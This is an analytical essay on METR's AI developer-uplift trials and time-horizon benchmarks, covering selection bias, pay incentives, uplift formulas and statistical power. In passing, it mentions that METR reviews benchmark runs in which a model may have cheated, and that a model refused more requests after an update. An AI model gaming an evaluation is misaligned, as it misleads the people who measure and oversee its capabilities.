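| 10 | 6 | 90% less | No |

All ten tasks take 600 minutes by hand and 462 with AI, a 23% saving (1.30x speedup). The seven submitted tasks take 420 minutes by hand and 408 with AI, a 3% saving (1.03x speedup). A trial with thousands of such developers would only measure the 3% more precisely.

METR's regression uses logarithms, which give extra weight to large proportional savings. Calculated this way, the saving is 36% across the full list of tasks but still 3% across the seven submitted. Withholding tasks can therefore lower METR's estimate by even more than the plain averages suggest.

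The bias is smaller if only some developers withhold tasks. If four in ten behave like this one and the other six submit everything, the trial includes 88% of all the tasks and shows a saving of 17%, when the true saving is 23%.

The example also assumes that the developer knows exactly which tasks AI will speed up. If the guesses were no better than chance, withholding three tasks would make no difference on average. The forecasts in METR's data were only slightly better than chance. If three in ten tasks were withheld, and each would have had the 12% saving that TFD found where developers expected the most help, including them would raise the overall figure only from 6% to about 8%. Withholding can hide a large speedup only if the withheld tasks differ from the submitted ones far more than the submitted ones differ from each other. The participant who described the 20-hour tasks clearly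 believed that the withheld tasks were that different.

### Unfinished tasks and divided attention

METR reported that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and that one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. The resulting bias depends on which tasks people abandon.

Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for each of four no-AI tasks. Two of them take two hours, but the other two would take six, and the developer gives up on those. The recorded average is two hours, when the average for all four tasks should be four. If AI would have brought that average down to two hours, the trial shows no effect even though AI halves the time. METR's adjustment for forecasts can't correct this, because all four forecasts were the same. If the developer had instead dropped the tasks with the longest forecasts, the adjustment would have removed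 much of the bias.

The first trial had a milder version of the problem. When a developer finished the work but nobody had reviewed it, Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review time with the average for tasks in the same condition. This is reasonable when the missing time is a small part of the task's total, but it doesn't work for tasks that nobody finished.

Analysts have no good way to handle the developer who finished no tasks without AI. If they keep that person's AI-allowed tasks, they have to compare them with other people's no-AI tasks, so the estimate of AI's effect also reflects differences between the developers. Dropping that person would remove another developer who may depend heavily on AI from the trial.

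Running several agents at once can make a trial underestimate or overestimate the speedup. If a developer runs agents on two tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finishes both in one hour, the correct speedup is 2x. The trial gets this result if the developer records half an hour for each task. If the developer records the full hour for each, the trial shows no saving. If the developer records only the ten minutes spent typing instructions for each task and forgets the time spent checking, the trial shows 6x.

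Participants in the first trial also sometimes worked on several tasks at once, but agents that work unattended make this much easier. The developers whose recorded task times are least reliable may also be the ones AI helps most. METR analysed its own staff's Claude Code sessions and found signs that people saved more time when they ran more agents at once.

### Is the estimate really a lower bound?

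METR argues that its estimate is likely a lower bound because of selection effects. Even if those effects all push the estimate down, the returning developers' 18% saving could still be too high by chance.

How far selection could have lowered the estimate depends on how much work is missing and how much AI speeds that work up:

$$s = (1 - m)\,s_{\text{in}} + m\,s_{\text{out}}$$

Here $s$ is the overall time saving, $s_{\text{in}}$ is the saving in the trial, $s_{\text{out}}$ is the saving on the missing work, and $m$ is the share of work that is missing, counted in the hours it would take without AI. Taking TFD's 6% for the saving in the trial gives these overall results:

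| Share of work missing | If AI halves the time for the missing work | If AI cuts it by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 15% less time (1.17x) | 23% less time (1.30x) |
| One-third | 21% less time (1.26x) | 34% less time (1.52x) |
| One-half | 28% less time (1.39x) | 48% less time (1.92x) |

So selection could easily hide an average speedup of 1.3x or 1.5x, but hiding a doubling is much harder unless most of the work is missing or the 6% is itself too low. Most of the work could be missing even if METR is right that the absent developers and tasks are each a minority. If a third of developers refuse and the rest withhold a third of their tasks, the trial covers only four-ninths of the work.

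Averages are also a poor guide to how much the heaviest users of AI gain. METR thinks it is probably missing data on these users in particular, and notes that they may be the people of most interest. AI could be making them several times as fast while the average developer gains much less.

Differences in quality between work done with and without AI are one of several things that could push the estimate the other way. If participants wrote fewer tests or less documentation with AI, part of the time saving is work they skipped, and the estimate is too high. If they wrote more tests with AI because tests took less effort, the estimate is too low. METR didn't report which way the differences went on average.

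A more serious objection is that some developers said that with agents they took on different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI's strengths. Including such tasks in the trial raises the measured time saving more than it raises the value of the work. In the first trial, however, METR saw little sign that people changed their tasks because they had AI.

If the withheld tasks in the invented example, 8 to 10, are dashboards that the developer would never have built by hand, then the developer would do only the other seven without AI. The trial's 3% is then the correct old-task uplift, and the 23% describes the new tasks. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) warns that such changes in the tasks people do make uplift studies hard to interpret over time. Cunningham, who also worked on METR's second trial, suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without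 AI. Their answers would help show whether withheld tasks are ordinary work or extras.

Participants also knew when they were working without AI, whereas a placebo in a drug trial can conceal who is getting the treatment. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists in randomized controlled trials (RCTs) and similar studies of AI uplift. The specialists described this knowledge as a source of expectancy effects, in which people's beliefs about a tool affect how they perform. A developer who resents doing a task by hand might do it slowly, which would make AI look better than it is. METR didn't report that this happened, but the participant who spoke of their head exploding may well have worked more slowly for this reason.

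METR is probably right about the direction of the bias in its estimate of time saved on the work developers now do. The missing developers and tasks look like a larger problem than the others. The argument is much weaker for value uplift, because the tasks that AI speeds up most may matter little.

### Why the problem grows as the tools improve

Participants give up more by working without AI as the tools improve, so METR expects the selection effects to grow. These effects could even make measured uplift fall while true uplift rises.

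Suppose a new model cuts tasks 6 and 7 in the invented example to 12 minutes each. The ten tasks now take 384 minutes with AI, so the true speed rises from 1.30x to 1.56x. But the developer now withholds tasks 6 and 7 as well. The remaining five take 306 minutes with AI and 300 without, so measured speed falls from 1.03x to 0.98x. This case is extreme because the new model doesn't help at all with those five tasks. If it did, the trial would detect some of the improvement. Still, the example shows that flat trial results over time wouldn't prove that uplift had stopped rising.

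The pay needed to keep such a developer in the trial also rises. Consider two tasks that each take an hour by hand, where the trial allows AI for one and forbids it for the other. If AI makes the developer $U$ times as fast, the pair takes $1 + 1/U$ hours, against $2/U$ hours with AI throughout. The trial therefore costs the developer $1 - 1/U$ hours, time in which they could have been working at the faster speed. If an hour of their unaided work is worth $v$ to them, that loss is worth $(U-1)v$. Spreading it over the hours the trial pays for gives the hourly rate at which taking part is just worthwhile:

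$$\text{break-even pay} = v\,\frac{U(U-1)}{U+1}$$

With an invented value of $100 for an hour of unaided work, the rates are:

| Speed the developer expects with AI | Break-even pay per hour |
|---|---|
| 1.2x | $11 |
| 2x | $67 |
| 3x | $150 |
| 5x | $333 |
| 10x | $818 |

The decision depends on the speedup the developer expects, whether or not they are right. Developers in METR's first trial expected about 1.32x, which gives a break-even rate of $18 an hour, so $150 an hour was ample. The calculation leaves out boredom and frustration, which would raise the break-even rate, and any wish to help with research, which would lower it.

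Under the same assumptions, $50 an hour is enough for developers who expect a speedup of up to about 1.8x from AI, and $150 is enough for those who expect up to 3x. Cutting the pay would therefore have lost METR the developers who expected between 1.8x and 3x. As expectations rise, more developers exceed the limit at either rate, so returning to $150 would bring some of them back but not those who expect 5x.

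METR's second trial can't show whether lower pay or higher expectations of AI made developers decline to work without it, because both changed between the trials. METR thinks expectations mattered more, based on its interviews and surveys. The participants' comments support this, since they describe how much they dislike working without AI and don't mention money. But METR heard mostly from people who had accepted $50, so their comments are poor evidence of how many developers the lower rate put off. A direct test would offer invited developers either $50 or $150, at random, and compare how many join and how many tasks they withhold. If refusals kept rising while pay stayed the same, that would also point to expectations.

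Better tools also make each measurement more expensive. At $50 an hour, METR would pay the participant $1,000 to do the 20-hour task without AI and $100 to do it with AI. At $150 an hour, the attempt without AI would cost $3,000. METR makes the same point in its survey report. The median respondent to that survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Trials may become increasingly expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

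### METR's remedies and what they would cost

The simplest remedy on METR's list is to pay participants more and run shorter, more intensive sessions. Giving up AI for a day is easier than giving it up for half of one's tasks over several months, so more people should agree to take part and follow the rules. But a short session is too short for a 20-hour task, and it may end before a reviewer asks for changes. The first trial counted making those changes as part of the work.

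It would also be harder to compare the new results with the old ones. Suppose METR paid $300 an hour for one-day sessions and found a speed of 1.5x. That might be because the tools had improved since the last trial, or because the keenest AI users had now joined. METR could partly solve this by running both designs side by side for a while, with the same tools, to measure the effect of the new design alone. But it would have to pay for two trials, one of them using a method it already considers unreliable.

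Another option is to randomize by developer, so that each participant uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, since tasks would no longer be assigned individually. But half the participants would have to give up AI completely, so METR expects more developers to refuse to take part. Participants could also leave after learning they were in the no-AI group, which would harm the comparison more than refusing beforehand.

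METR also warns that this design is less able to detect an effect. When each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill and working style largely cancel out. When each developer works under only one condition, those differences add noise. The equivalent number of independent tasks can be estimated by dividing the total number of tasks by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of tasks per developer and $\rho$ is the correlation between one developer's tasks. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 798 tasks provide as much information as about 220 independent ones. With this design, the first trial would have had only eight developers in each group.

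In a fixed-task trial, everyone works on the same assigned task, so participants can't withhold the tasks that AI helps with most or add tasks that suit AI. Researchers can also watch participants more closely and keep them from doing unrelated work while an agent runs. METR calls this a return to a simpler design, because letting developers choose their own tasks was the novel feature of its first trial.

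The drawback of fixed tasks is that participants no longer work on projects they have known for years, which was central to the 19% slowdown. A fixed-task result would therefore be easier to compare with older experiments that assigned tasks than with METR's own trials. People could also still refuse to join if they might have to do the task without AI. Some researchers now avoid the no-AI condition altogether. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests comparing people who use successive models, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two models.

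METR's list also includes surveys, records of ordinary work and more benchmark tasks for agents. None of these requires anyone to stop using AI, but they give up the main advantage of a trial, which is random assignment of who uses AI on which task.

### What specialists say about control groups and changing models

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached in July and August 2025, before METR had results from its second trial. Most participants came from American universities and independent research institutions, and only one came from an AI company. The participants discussed 16 studies, six of them about biology, so only part of their experience comes from software. But several of the problems they reported closely resemble METR's.

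The specialists reported that studies define "without AI" differently. Some give the control group basic internet search, while others allow help from human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures only what it adds to the older tools.

The meaning of "without AI" can also change over time. METR's first trial allowed search engines in the no-AI condition, and Becker and colleagues note that some search engines use AI behind the scenes. If search engines give better AI answers, developers work faster in the no-AI condition and measured uplift falls, even though their coding tools are as good as before.

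Participants told not to use AI may also use it secretly, which speeds up the no-AI tasks and so lowers measured uplift. One specialist said that a patient in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug, but someone told not to use AI can easily find a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues list several countermeasures, including restricted laptops, blocked websites and a post-study amnesty that lets participants admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Screen recordings in the first trial also let METR check whether developers followed the rules. Stricter controls would probably put off more of the developers who dislike working without AI, and would take the rest further from how they normally work.

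Models can change during a study, sometimes without notice. A specialist working on a cybersecurity experiment saw a model refuse more requests after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison stays fair but measures the effect of a changing tool. If participants have different versions at the same time, the AI condition is no longer the same for everyone.

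Paskov and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep fixed versions of their models available for the length of a study. That would suit an experiment on one particular model. METR wanted to know how much AI was helping developers at the time, so it let them use the latest tools. Its second trial therefore measures an average across the tools they used from August 2025 onwards. Freezing the tools would have made the result easier to interpret, but it would have gone out of date sooner.

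"Comparison over time is very difficult," another specialist said, because even the same participants will know more about using AI six months later. Repeating a trial with a newer model also means recruiting people again, which isn't necessary when researchers run the model on an existing benchmark. Trial results therefore arrive much more slowly than benchmark results, which can appear with every new model, and more things change between trials.

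One specialist suggested studying the gradual rollouts that companies often do anyway. If logistics determine which employees get a new tool first, researchers can compare them with those still waiting, and nobody has to volunteer to give up AI. This works best when the people waiting don't already have a similar tool, and such people are becoming scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output. It could estimate the effects of particular models only by comparing AI users with non-users, and non-users became rare after each release.

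## How much should uplift rise when the time horizon doubles, and could a trial detect it?

A trial needs a prediction to test, even if every developer is willing to join. In simple models, uplift rises by much less than a factor of two when the time horizon doubles, because AI speeds up only part of a developer's work. Under other assumptions, uplift can rise as fast as the horizon, or briefly faster.

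### The time-share formula

Let $f$ be the share of working time, measured before AI, that goes on tasks AI speeds up, and let $s$ be the speedup on those tasks. Everything else takes as long as it did before, so

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

METR's hypothetical engineer spends four hours a day on pull requests and four on documents. If AI speeds up only the pull requests, $f$ is 0.5, and each doubling of $s$ helps less than the one before:

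| Speedup on pull requests | Hours for the old day's work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 1.33x |
| 4x | 5 | 1.6x |
| 8x | 4.5 | 1.78x |
| Instant | 4 | 2x |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, applies it to a project in which engineers spend 20% of the time producing candidate designs. If that step became 20 times as fast, the whole project would be only 1.235 times as fast. If the step became instant, the project would be 1.25 times as fast.

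### When longer tasks come within reach

A longer horizon should also raise $f$, because agents can finish tasks that used to be too long for them. How much it rises depends on how developers divide their hours between short and long tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that converting a horizon into a speedup would require detailed records of how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand. An invented example can still show how these quantities combine.

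Suppose a developer has two weeks of work that would take 80 hours without AI. Meetings and other work that AI doesn't affect take 16 hours. The 15-minute tasks take 16 hours in total, as do the one-hour tasks and the four-hour tasks, and a single 16-hour task takes up the rest. As in the earlier example, an agent with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. When the agent fails, the developer does the task by hand.

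Let $f$ now be the share of all the work that the agent completes. If instructing and checking the agent took no time, the speedup would be $1/(1-f)$. Suppose instead that they take 20% as long as doing the task by hand, whether or not the agent succeeds. Delegating a task then saves time on average only if the agent has a better than 20% chance of success.

With a one-hour horizon, the agent completes 80% of the 15-minute tasks and half of the one-hour tasks. After subtracting the 20% of time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, the developer saves 60% of the 16 hours of 15-minute tasks and 30% of the 16 hours of one-hour tasks, or 14.4 hours in all. The total falls from 80 hours to 65.6, a speedup of 1.22x.

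| Horizon | Work the agent could complete ($f$) | Speedup if checking is free | Speedup with instructing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31% | 1.45x | 1.22x |
| 2 hours | 40% | 1.67x | 1.35x |
| 4 hours | 49% | 1.95x | 1.49x |
| 8 hours | 57% | 2.33x | 1.70x |
| 16 hours | 65% | 2.82x | 1.94x |
| 32 hours | 70% | 3.37x | 2.19x |

The horizon grows 32-fold in this table, while uplift with checking doesn't quite double. Each doubling of the horizon raises that uplift by 10% to 14%, compared with 15% to 21% if checking took no time. Uplift can't exceed 2.8x, because the meetings and the checking would remain even if the agent never failed. The gains are fairly steady only because the example includes long tasks that the agent gets better at as its horizon grows. Uplift would level off much sooner for a developer whose tasks all took under an hour.

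Checking may also take up a larger share of longer tasks. An agent with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but METR expects it to fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. If instructing and checking took 40% of the time needed to do the four-hour and 16-hour tasks by hand, the speedup at a 32-hour horizon would be 1.86x instead of 2.19x.

Kwa (2026) got a higher figure from a tabletop exercise at METR. Three researchers pretended to do two days of their own work with agents that had a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times that of the best models then available. Most participants estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with the real tools of February 2026. Kwa calculated from the 3x estimate that speedup would be proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39, or about 1.31x per doubling. The 5x estimate would give 1.48x.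 These estimates are best read as informed guesses, because nobody did the actual work and Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed them.

### How uplift could rise faster

Under the same formula, the speedup could also grow quickly. Once agents do most of the work almost instantly, the speedup depends on the share left to developers. If each doubling of the time horizon halved that share, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the speedup would also double each time, from 2x to 4x to 8x.

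METR's (2026) forecasting model for AI research works much like this. $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. Late in the process, each step of progress removes a constant fraction of the remaining human work. In the model, $f$ is between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x, though METR calls the inputs "basically educated guesses".

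Going from 50% to 73% automation would raise the speedup in this model from 2x to 3.7x, and would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year in the model (fivefold from efficiency and 2.6-fold from computing power), so the rise would take seven to 20 months. If effective compute kept growing at that rate, uplift would eventually grow by a factor of 1.8 to 5.5 a year. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows faster, by a factor of 6.9 a year. Automation also speeds up research in the model, which makes AI improve faster. Uplift could then grow more quickly, but the horizon presumably would too.

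Delegating whole projects could help more than this if supervision took a fixed amount of time. A developer who spends 30 minutes briefing an agent and judging the result, regardless of task length, gets an 8x speedup on a successful four-hour task and 16x on an eight-hour one. A fixed supervision time is plausible when the developer can check the result quickly, for example with existing tests, but much less plausible when someone has to read and understand every line.

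Uplift could also jump when agents become reliable enough to trust. Suppose a developer works only on eight-hour projects and delegates one only if the agent has at least an 80% chance of success. Instructing the agent and checking its work take 5% of the time the project would take by hand. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance of success is 67%, so the developer does everything by hand. With a 32-hour horizon, it is 80%, and a project takes an average of 25% of the original time: 5% for supervision, plus a one-in-five chance of having to do the whole project by hand. Uplift therefore quadruples when the horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours. The next doubling multiplies uplift by only 1.55, so uplift outpaces the horizon only temporarily.

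Running many agents in parallel removes waiting time but still requires the developer's attention. If each hour's worth of work needs ten minutes of attention, a developer can complete at most six hours' worth in an hour, however many agents are running. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted work, derives a similar limit by assuming that agents can't speed up the parts of a task that need fresh human thought. It also notes the standard reply, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use extra capacity to take on more routine work instead of finishing the same work sooner.

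Some developers seem to produce far more with agents. The research group Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days in OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex on which one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. A language model estimated those times, and Epoch treats them as only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

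### Which assumptions decide how fast uplift grows

Much depends on whether people can replace slow work with fast work. The time-share formula assumes that they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Cunningham gives a more general formula for the value of a person's output, assuming that they divide their time to get the most from it:

$$\text{value uplift} = \big((1-f) + f\,s^{\,\varepsilon-1}\big)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

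The elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, measures how easily one kind of work can take the place of another. At zero, people need both in fixed proportions, and the time-share formula applies. When the two are perfect substitutes, people spend all their time on the faster one. The square-root value formula for METR's engineer has an elasticity of 1, the limit of the formula as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1. With $f$ at 0.5, the results are:

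| Speedup on half the work | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x | 4x |
| 8x | 1.78x | 2.83x | 4.5x | 8x |

The choice of elasticity makes little difference when uplift is small but a large difference when uplift is large. METR (2026) also uses an elasticity of 1 as a starting point when it infers researchers' uplift from the growth in their code output.

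Cunningham suspects that AI-assisted work is mostly a substitute for other work, which would favor the right-hand columns. But Cunningham also thinks AI mostly speeds up things people wouldn't otherwise spend time on, such as extra fact-checking and charts, so $f$ starts out small. A fivefold speedup on 10% of the work raises output by only 8.7% if the elasticity is 0 and only 40% if it is 2.

Some work can't be replaced by doing more of other work. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* imagines AI that is vastly better than people at most AI research activities but barely helps with ten of them. If those ten make up even 1% of the workload, progress can't speed up by more than 100x. The contributor concedes that skill at one activity can partly make up for slowness in another, since a researcher who chooses excellent experiments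 needs to run fewer.

Kwa sketches a future METR project that takes about 42 days but needs only about eight hours of work by agents. Most of the remaining time is spent on experiments, reviews and waiting for access to a model, so faster agents would hardly bring the finish date forward. But one person could run several such projects at once, so the working hours per project might still fall. METR's trials measure working hours, so they could show a large speedup even if projects took almost as many weeks as before.

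For now, slow growth in uplift seems more likely for experts on mature projects. These projects have strict review standards, many of them unwritten, so larger changes probably need more supervision. Fast growth is more likely in new projects with thorough automated tests, where developers don't have to fit the code around years of old decisions.

### What the two trials imply for each doubling

The improvement between the two trials is the first trial's time ratio divided by the second's. This is 1.19/0.82, or about 1.45x, for the returning developers and 1.19/0.96, or about 1.24x, for the new recruits.

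The first trial ran from February to June 2025, with its midpoint in mid-April. The second began in August, and METR published the results the following February, so its midpoint was around mid-November. In the seven months between those midpoints, a horizon that doubles every 131 days goes through 1.63 doublings and grows about threefold.

METR's published intervals also give a rough margin of error. Becker and colleagues calculated theirs on the log scale, as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the distance between the logs of the two ends by 3.92 therefore recovers the standard error. This gives 0.079 for the first trial, 0.144 for the returning developers and 0.063 for the new recruits. For two independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

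$$\sqrt{0.079^2 + 0.144^2} \approx 0.164$$

The figure for the returning developers is 1.45x. Its log is 0.372, and the interval around it runs from 0.05 to 0.69, or 1.05x to 2.0x. Dividing the logs by 1.63, the number of doublings, gives the improvement per doubling.

| | Returning developers | New recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement between trials | 1.45x | 1.24x |
| Rough 95% interval | 1.05x to 2.0x | 1.02x to 1.5x |
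| Improvement per doubling of the horizon | 1.26x | 1.14x |
| Rough 95% interval | 1.03x to 1.53x | 1.01x to 1.29x |

Both central estimates fall in the range the simple models predict. The intervals are too wide to choose between those models, since rises of 1.1x and 1.28x per doubling would both fit.

The trials are much more informative about whether uplift grew as fast as the horizon. If uplift had grown threefold, the returning developers' time ratio would have fallen from 1.19 to about 0.39, so tasks would have taken 61% less time with AI. METR found a saving of 18%, and the upper end of its interval is 38%. Selection could hide a gap that large only in extreme circumstances. If AI saved 6% of the time on the work in the trial, as TFD found across the whole sample, about two-thirds of all work would have to be missing from the trial, and AI would have to cut the time for that work by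 90%.

The calculation assumes the two trials' errors are independent, which is doubtful for the returning developers because they took part in both. It also uses the first trial's figure for all sixteen developers as the baseline for both groups. Adding the between-trial standard deviation of 0.19 from the medical data to each trial widens the returning developers' interval to between 0.78x and 2.7x. This interval includes no improvement but still excludes threefold growth.

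The threefold figure is approximate. Developers in the first trial did most of their tasks in February and March, and METR had only about 300 of the second trial's 800 tasks by the end of its September-to-November reporting period. Measured by when developers did the work, the gap between the trials is closer to nine months, and the horizon grew about fourfold. The improvements per doubling then drop to 1.19x for the returning developers and 1.11x for the new recruits. If we instead keep the seven-month gap and use METR's 196.5-day doubling time for models since 2019, the horizon only doubled, and the improvements rise to 1.41x and 1.22x. METR also gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which would imply a fivefold increase over the same seven months.

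Comparing individual models gives a similar range. On METR's original task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a common choice in the first trial, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both available during the second trial, had horizons of 122 and 138 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached 289 minutes. The newer models' horizons were therefore about two to five times as long.

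### The smallest change that trials could reveal

Suppose METR ran two more trials, each with a standard error of 0.07, about midway between those of the first trial and the new recruits. The standard error of the change between them would be about 0.099. The estimated improvement would have to be at least 1.21x, or 1.96 standard errors, for the interval to exclude no change.

But if the true improvement were exactly 1.21x, about half of such pairs of trials would miss it by chance. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 0.277 on the log scale, or an improvement of 1.32x. How long uplift takes to rise by that much depends on its growth per doubling of the horizon:

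| True rise in uplift per doubling | Time needed for a 1.32x rise |
|---|---|
| 1.1x | 12 to 13 months |
| 1.14x | 9 months |
| 1.26x | 5 months |
| 2x (same rate as the horizon) | Under 2 months |

Two trials a few months apart could therefore confirm that uplift was growing as fast as the horizon, but would probably miss the slower growth that the models predict. Larger trials would help, but detecting a 1.15x improvement would take about 150 developers in each, if each provided as much information as a new recruit did.

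A longer series of trials is a better use of the same effort. Five trials spaced one doubling apart, each with a standard error of 0.07, would span 17 months. Fitting a line through their results would give an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise as small as 1.06x per doubling. METR suggests repeated uplift studies as one way to estimate how fast automation grows with AI capability.

These figures all assume that trials differ only in the AI and sampling error. With a between-trial standard deviation of 0.19, the true change would have to be about 2.2x, instead of 1.32x, for a pair of trials to detect it, and the series of five would need a rise of about 1.2x per doubling. Adding developers to each trial wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't reduce the variation between trials.

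Growing selection effects are harder to overcome than random variation because they bias every trial in the same direction. If they lowered measured uplift by another 6% with each trial, even five perfectly precise trials would fail to detect a true rise of about 6% per trial.

### Trials take longer than a doubling

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but METR often has to restart some of them, and people review the ones in which the model may have cheated. The first uplift trial took about five months from its first tasks to publication, and the second took at least six, not counting recruitment beforehand. In six months, the time horizon doubles 1.4 times, growing about 2.6-fold.

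The tools therefore change during a trial and again before anyone reads the result. Developers finished most of the first trial's tasks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, but the model was already available when METR published. Its horizon on the original suite was 86 minutes, about one and a half times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second trial's midpoint was about three months before publication. If each doubling of the time horizon multiplies uplift by 1.14 to 1.26, uplift would have risen another 10% to 17% in those three months.

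Much of this delay is avoidable. Participants in the second trial completed about 14 tasks each. If those tasks averaged two hours, as in the first trial, each participant did about 28 hours of work, less than a normal working week. The trial took months because developers fitted the tasks around their other commitments. The short, intensive sessions that METR has proposed to reduce selection could also produce results within a single doubling, if METR had developers ready to start when a new model came out.

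## How sound is the benchmark trend as a yardstick?

The estimates of uplift per doubling treated growth in the time horizon as known and uplift as uncertain. That was reasonable for the models in METR's two trials, whose horizons ranged from about one to five hours. It became less reasonable in February 2026, when METR tested a model that could already do most of METR's longest tasks.

### Too few long tasks for Claude Opus 4.6

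The newsletter Natural 20 reported that METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 98 hours. By early March the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

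The top of the later interval is 12 times the bottom, which is about 16 months of growth for a horizon that doubles every 131 days. So the data are consistent with both a model barely better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and one more than a year ahead of the trend.

The interval is so wide because only tasks near the horizon help much in locating it. Under the invented success curve used earlier, $p = h/(h+t)$, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 98% of ten-minute tasks, and one with a 20-hour horizon succeeds on 99%. METR would need thousands of ten-minute tasks to tell them apart. On ten-hour tasks, the success rates are 50% and 67%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

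Suppose an agent's horizon is 12 hours and METR has $n$ tasks of about that length, so that each result is close to a coin flip. On the same curve, the standard error of $\log h$ is $2/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% interval runs from 12 hours divided by $e^{3.92/\sqrt{n}}$ to 12 hours multiplied by it:

| Tasks near the horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 32 | 6 to 24 hours |
| 8 | 3 to 48 hours |
| 2 | 45 minutes to 192 hours |

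METR runs each task six times, but an agent often passes all six runs or fails all six, so repeat runs add much less information than new tasks do.

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 soon solved many of the added tasks. In the same post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These successes are good evidence against a short horizon. To rule out a very long one, METR would have needed failures on much longer tasks, and it had few of those, so the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below.

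Small choices in the analysis also matter more at the top of the range. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Such penalties usually make the curve flatter. If an agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, a curve with a steepness of 1 puts its horizon at 16 hours, while a steepness of 0.8 puts it at 23. The steepness matters much less for a weaker agent, because METR has plenty of tasks on both sides of that agent's horizon. The correction came between the two estimates for Opus 4.6 and probably explains most of the drop from 14.5 hours to 12, which is small compared with the sampling error.

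On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

The human times are less reliable for long tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on estimated times for 29% of its tasks, and Cotra says this is more common for the long ones. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

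ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would affect the trend as well. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

All this limits what another uplift trial could establish. Opus 4.5's horizon is about five hours, so Opus 4.6's is 1.3 doublings longer if it is 12 hours and 3.7 doublings longer if it is 66 hours. If a trial found uplift 1.3 times as high with Opus 4.6, uplift would have risen 1.23x per doubling at 12 hours but 1.07x at 66 hours. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and errors in the human times would partly cancel out.

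METR's two uplift trials avoided most of these problems. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths, ending at about 30 minutes, in which longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. The models in the trials had time horizons above that range and well below 16 hours. METR therefore had a fairly good benchmark for that period, but lost it at about the time it stopped trusting its uplift trial.

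### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. METR has added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

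The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

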